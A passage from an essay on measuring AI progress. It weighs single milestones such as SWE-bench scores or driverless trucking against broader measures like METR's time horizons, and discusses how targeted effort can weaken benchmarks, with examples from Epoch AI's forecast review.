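The range of tasks tested limits what a long time horizon predicts. A model that can do a day's programming may be unable to drive a truck for a day, and a history essay that takes a pupil two hours takes a model a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is better evidence about automating software work than about general intelligence.

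### Whether to use single milestones at all

A famous milestone attracts people who want to pass it by any means. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can fix faults in real software. According to a review of forecasts for 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute, forecasters expected fast progress on it partly because companies tune their models for the test and some people's job is to raise the score. Such efforts can weaken a test even if nobody cheats. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers compete on one benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that happen to suit it.

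But targeted effort can also be informative when it fails. Arai's history program still got low marks after years of work, which was much better evidence that stitching sentences together was not enough than a lack of attempts would have been. New questions also make it harder to prepare for the test without preparing for the subject.

The objection that single milestones reward narrow solutions is harder to answer. In a chapter for the OECD, Anthony Cohn notes that a competition on one aspect of AI may seem a more achievable way to measure progress, but that researchers often call its problem AI-complete. If they were right, one task would be enough to measure progress toward general AI, but driving on prepared streets suggests that they can easily be wrong. Cohn observes that robot competitions are among the few that test several abilities in one system, which makes them more useful for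 measuring general progress.

Another remedy is to give the machine unannounced tasks after it passes the published test. For example, after a machine has written its history essays, the examiners could question it about them, as Turing imagined, and then ask it to learn a small subject they have just made up. A narrow system might pass the published test but would probably fail these tasks. Its developers couldn't train it for them without making it more general.

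Defenders of single milestones can reply that the alternatives are harder to understand and easier to revise. Most people can picture a truck delivering freight across a country with nobody in the cab, but few could say what a 12-hour time horizon means. A measure's makers can also change its tasks or weights, as METR did for good reasons, and old results are then no longer comparable with new ones. A concrete event, such as Stanley crossing the desert in 2005, doesn't need to be recalculated. Such events can still be reinterpreted, as the arguments over "self-driving" show, but those arguments are about a phrase that never had a fixed rule for what counts.

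Real-world milestones also capture things that benchmarks miss. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review were nearly right about how models would score on hard mathematics (median forecast 40%, actual 40.7%) and on a set of machine-learning problems. They were much less accurate about the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI also warns that a high score on the machine-learning problems doesn't mean that AI can take over AI research, because the problems are tidy and give quick feedback. Finding out whether a machine can do a researcher's or a truck driver's job eventually requires testing it on the job.
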